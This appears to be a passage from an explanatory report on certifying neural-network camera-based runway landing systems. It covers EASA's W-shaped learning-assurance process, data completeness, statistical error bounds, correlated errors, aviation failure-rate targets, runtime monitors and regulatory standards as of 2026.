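| Heading relative to the runway, pitch and roll | Less than 30°, 20° and 30° |
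| Visibility | More than 4 km |
| Height of the sun | More than 5° above the horizon |
| Runway | Hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

These conditions partly answer Goodfellow and Papernot's request for a definition of the legal inputs. Anyone can check whether a flight meets them, but they don't fully determine what appears in the image. Two pictures taken from the same position in the same sunlight can show different trees, tyre marks, shadows and parked vehicles.

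Balduzzi and colleagues go from conditions to pictures by assuming a probability distribution over the images the camera will receive in service. They acknowledge that any method with guarantees for unseen data "has to set explicit and strong assumptions about the input data space". The guarantee is an average over that distribution, so it doesn't cover a false runway that someone paints on a field to deceive the system.

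### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They work down from the whole aircraft's requirements to each part's, build the parts, and work back up, checking each level against its requirements. This process doesn't suit neural networks, because nobody writes their millions of internal numbers to meet a requirement or can review them one by one. EASA and Daedalean therefore added steps for data and learning, making the process W-shaped.

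1. Engineers derive requirements for the data from the requirements for the system, including its conditions of use.
2. They collect and label three separate sets of images: a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set.
3. They choose the candidate designs, the measures of performance and the targets before training starts.
4. They train the candidates and select one, using only the training and validation sets.
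5. They run the selected network on the test set and study its errors. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They test the converted network again.
8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that no test images influenced the training.

The second round of tests is necessary because conversion can change the network. Engineers may store its numbers less precisely or remove some of them to make the network faster, and the new hardware may calculate differently.

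Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. This keeps the test images away from the developers and also checks the requirements. If the separate team's images differ noticeably from the developers' images, the written conditions of use were probably ambiguous.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA asks for data that are complete and representative. Complete data cover all the conditions of use. Representative data must also contain those conditions in the same proportions as real operations.

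Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the completeness of their data by dividing each of three position variables into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one training or validation image. The empty cells correspond to dangerous situations, such as a steep approach from far to one side, where pictures are hard to collect. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and included too little bad weather. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data are not complete enough, as they expected for a project of this size.

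Yang and Rinard also divided positions into cells, but they verified every picture possible in each cell. Here a single photograph fills a cell. Finer coverage also soon becomes impractical. Dividing each of eight variables (six for the aircraft's position and orientation, two for the sun's position) into ten intervals would give 10⁸ cells, so a million images could fill at most 1% of them.

Representativeness and completeness also conflict. Pilots rarely fly dangerous approaches, so a representative sample contains few of them, but a complete sample must contain many. Developers can fill the gaps with altered or computer-generated pictures, but these may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output. A test set with extra dangerous approaches also no longer matches ordinary flying, so to calculate the overall error rate, developers have to weight each kind of approach by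 how often it occurs.

### A bound on the errors

EASA calls a generalisation guarantee a crucial part of learning assurance. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend a bound based on a large test set, because bounds based on training and the network's complexity are still too weak.

The network predicts a standard deviation for each of its six estimates, as a measure of its own uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by this prediction. If the network judges its uncertainty correctly and has no bias, these normalised errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that they are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on n test images is then within

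zσ/√n

of μ, where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds in size with probability δ.

In the worked example, n is a million, δ is about 8 in a billion, and σ is at most 5, a deliberately high limit. This makes z about 5.8 and the margin 5.8 × 5/1,000, or 0.029. A similar calculation gives limits for σ. The table shows the results for three of the six estimates.

| Estimate | Measured mean | Range for μ | Measured standard deviation | Range for σ |
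|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position of the point where the edges meet | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Position of the runway's near end | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

Under the assumptions, the probability that the ranges for all six estimates hold at once is above 99.99999%. The standard deviations are below 1, so the network overstates its uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

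The million test images did not exist, so Balduzzi and colleagues took the means and standard deviations from the validation set. They assumed that a million test images would give the same values, an assumption they call optimistic. They calculate that collecting a million images at six per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

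They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors on it were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. Including it would have added a consistent offset to the system's estimates of the descent angle. Excluding it makes the example tidier, but the calculated limits then don't cover runways where the network's errors are biased, and a generalisation guarantee should cover that kind of failure.

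The bell-curve assumption matters most for large errors, which are the dangerous ones. The limits in the last row of the table are an example. If the errors follow a bell curve exactly, an error of more than five predicted standard deviations occurs in about one image in 100 million. Without that assumption, testing a million independent images and finding no such error would only support a limit of three in a million, at 95% confidence. The assumption therefore makes the limit about 300 times lower, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors departed from a bell curve mostly at the extremes.

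### From one image to a whole approach

One bad image doesn't make an aircraft crash, so the requirements for the landing system concern failures over time. One requirement limits the probability that the system fails to detect a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. The error rate per image is not enough to calculate this probability, because errors in successive images are not independent. At six images per second, the aircraft hardly moves between images, so glare or an unusual surface that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next.

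Suppose an approach lasts 90 seconds, which gives 540 images, and the first network misses the runway in 1% of all images. The system fails if it misses the runway for a full second, or six images in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of six in a row starting at any given image would be 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. The table compares independent misses with two other patterns that have the same error rate per image.

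| Pattern of misses | Chance of a failure during an approach |
|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | About 1 in 2 billion |
| In runs that average ten images | About 27% |
| Every image in 1% of approaches, none in the rest | 1% |

Assuming independence can therefore make a useless system look safe enough for an airliner. Judging the real system requires knowing how long its errors last. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this and also compared the system's output with and without a Kalman filter, which combines successive estimates with a model of how the aircraft moves. The filter averages out brief errors, but it can't remove one that persists throughout an approach, like the offset on the excluded runway.

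Correlated images also weaken the bound. If errors barely change over ten seconds, 60 successive images provide about as much information as one. The million images are then equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones, and the margin on the mean grows from 0.029 to about 0.22. Filming at 30 images per second would yield a million images in nine hours of flight, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that these would be less diverse.

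Even the number of approaches can overstate the evidence about how the system will perform at an airport it has never seen. At 90 seconds each, 46 hours of flight contain about 1,850 approaches. If these involve only 50 runways, they provide only 50 independent trials of the network on a new runway. If the network fails on none of them, the test-set rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 6% of runways, provided that the 50 are a random sample.

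### Aviation's failure-rate targets

Aviation authorities classify failures by their consequences and set a maximum rate for each class. The examples below come from the hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, and the limits are those customary for airliners and for light single-engine aircraft. The last column applies the test-set rule to flight hours.

| Class | Example | Limit per hour, airliner | Limit per hour, light aircraft | Failure-free hours needed to show each limit |
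|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Guidance stops and the pilot lands by eye | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 for both |
| Major | Guidance is wrong and the pilot gets no warning | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 or 30,000 |
| Hazardous | An autonomous aircraft loses guidance and no other system detects it | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30 million or 300,000 |
| Catastrophic | An autonomous aircraft gets wrong guidance and no other system detects it | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 3 billion or 3 million |

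The 46 hours of flight in the worked example are far below any of these figures. Even with no failures, they would support only an upper limit of about 6.5% per hour on the failure rate.

A failure's class depends on both the network and the rest of the aircraft. With a pilot on board, wrong guidance without a warning is classed as a major failure, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. An autonomous aircraft could follow the same guidance into the ground. Developers also assign each function an assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be, with level A the strictest. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function level C when it assists a pilot and level A when it controls the landing.

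### Monitors and backups

The test-set evidence applies only to images from the assumed distribution, so the landing system also has a monitor that checks for images from outside that distribution. The monitor gives each image a score and rejects those above a threshold. To test it, Balduzzi and colleagues used pictures from flights in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway pictures, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were genuine. With a looser threshold, it accepted 99.1% of the genuine pictures, but only 87.6% of the pictures it accepted were genuine.

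The examples of wrongly rejected pictures show runways that were very near, very far away or hard to see, at the edge of the system's operating conditions. The monitor therefore makes the system less available where the system is least reliable, which is a reasonable trade-off. But the test used only one kind of unsuitable picture, and the monitor might do worse on others, such as pictures of a runway under repair. It also can't help when the network makes an error on an ordinary picture.

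The network's predicted uncertainty provides some protection against misreadings. Balduzzi and colleagues combine several networks so that disagreement among them raises the predicted uncertainty. The system can withhold guidance when that uncertainty is too high. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that locate the corners and markings of a runway. Disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the networks share, as in the melting example.

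The remaining risk is an error that persists, looks plausible and triggers no monitor. When the system only advises, the pilot has to catch the error. For an autonomous aircraft, Balduzzi and colleagues require an independent system that checks the guidance against other sensors.

Such a check can greatly reduce the reliability that the network must be shown to have. Suppose the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a conventional cross-check misses at most one wrong output in a million. The network may then give wrong guidance once in 1,000 hours, a rate that 3,000 failure-free hours would support. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the two systems fail independently. A second camera would be a poor cross-check because it would be exposed to the same glare.

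Satellite navigation is a better check on the camera, since it works on entirely different principles. However, one aim of the FAA project was to find out whether the landing system could serve as a backup when satellite signals are jammed or falsified. Satellite navigation can't be used to check the camera then, so the aircraft needs a third source of information.

Flight tests in Florida in March 2021 showed that some failures come from outside the network. Daedalean's prototype flew 18 approaches and, as AVweb reported, detected a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 kilometres away. On the first flight, guidance dropped out temporarily during two approaches. On the second flight, guidance was slightly wrong because the runway database contained incorrect data. The prototype had no working monitor to warn of either problem, and a monitor that examines only the images would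 not detect a database error.

### How far statistical evidence can go

Balduzzi and colleagues propose pilot assistance in small private aircraft as a "low-risk first implementation". Landings account for 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes, and at the time every landing instrument available to these aircraft needed ground equipment or satellite signals. The system works only in daylight and good visibility, when the pilot can land without it. Thousands of hours of testing are feasible and could provide much of the evidence needed at this level of risk. The argument depends on pilots continuing to look out of the window once they are used to guidance that is nearly always right.

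Larger manufacturers are also gathering statistical evidence. Acubed (2025), an Airbus innovation centre, describes "massive statistical testing" of vision-based landing that supplements real flight data with synthetic images. As with the image generator in the runway proof, the result depends on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

Others doubt that such evidence can reach the highest safety levels. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that retail and entertainment adopted AI widely because failures there are not catastrophic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year FAA project, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Three billion hours of failure-free flight would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years,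 and the earlier hours might no longer count after any change to the network.

Developers of conventional flight software rely on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and reviewing it, rather than on three billion hours of testing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the existing standards are insufficient for AI because its development starts from data rather than requirements. The W-shaped process restores some of this discipline for the data and the training, but not for the network's individual decisions. At the highest level, a network therefore lacks both the traditional evidence and enough statistical evidence to replace it.

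The two positions are compatible for a system that only advises a pilot. They differ on autonomous landing, where the case for using a network depends on how much of the risk an independent check can remove. The network needs to be only moderately reliable if a conventional system can recognise every dangerous output. But if no conventional system can judge the runway as well as the network does, the network has to meet the target on its own, and no feasible amount of testing can show that it does.

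### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA sorts AI applications into three levels: assistance to people (level 1), cooperation between people and AI (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). The second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets objectives for levels 1 and 2 and scales them to the risk. The landing system is one of the paper's examples. The paper is not binding, and EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects.

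Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposal for binding rules in November 2025, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new version of the concept paper, which adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

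The industry is writing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart. In 2021 the committee expected to finish by the end of 2022. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE also plans a supporting document and an analysis of reinforcement learning, both with a target date of June 2027.

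Airbus was still presenting its own landing system as research in 2026. The system analyses runway features in camera images to give crews and aircraft systems another source of position information, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*.
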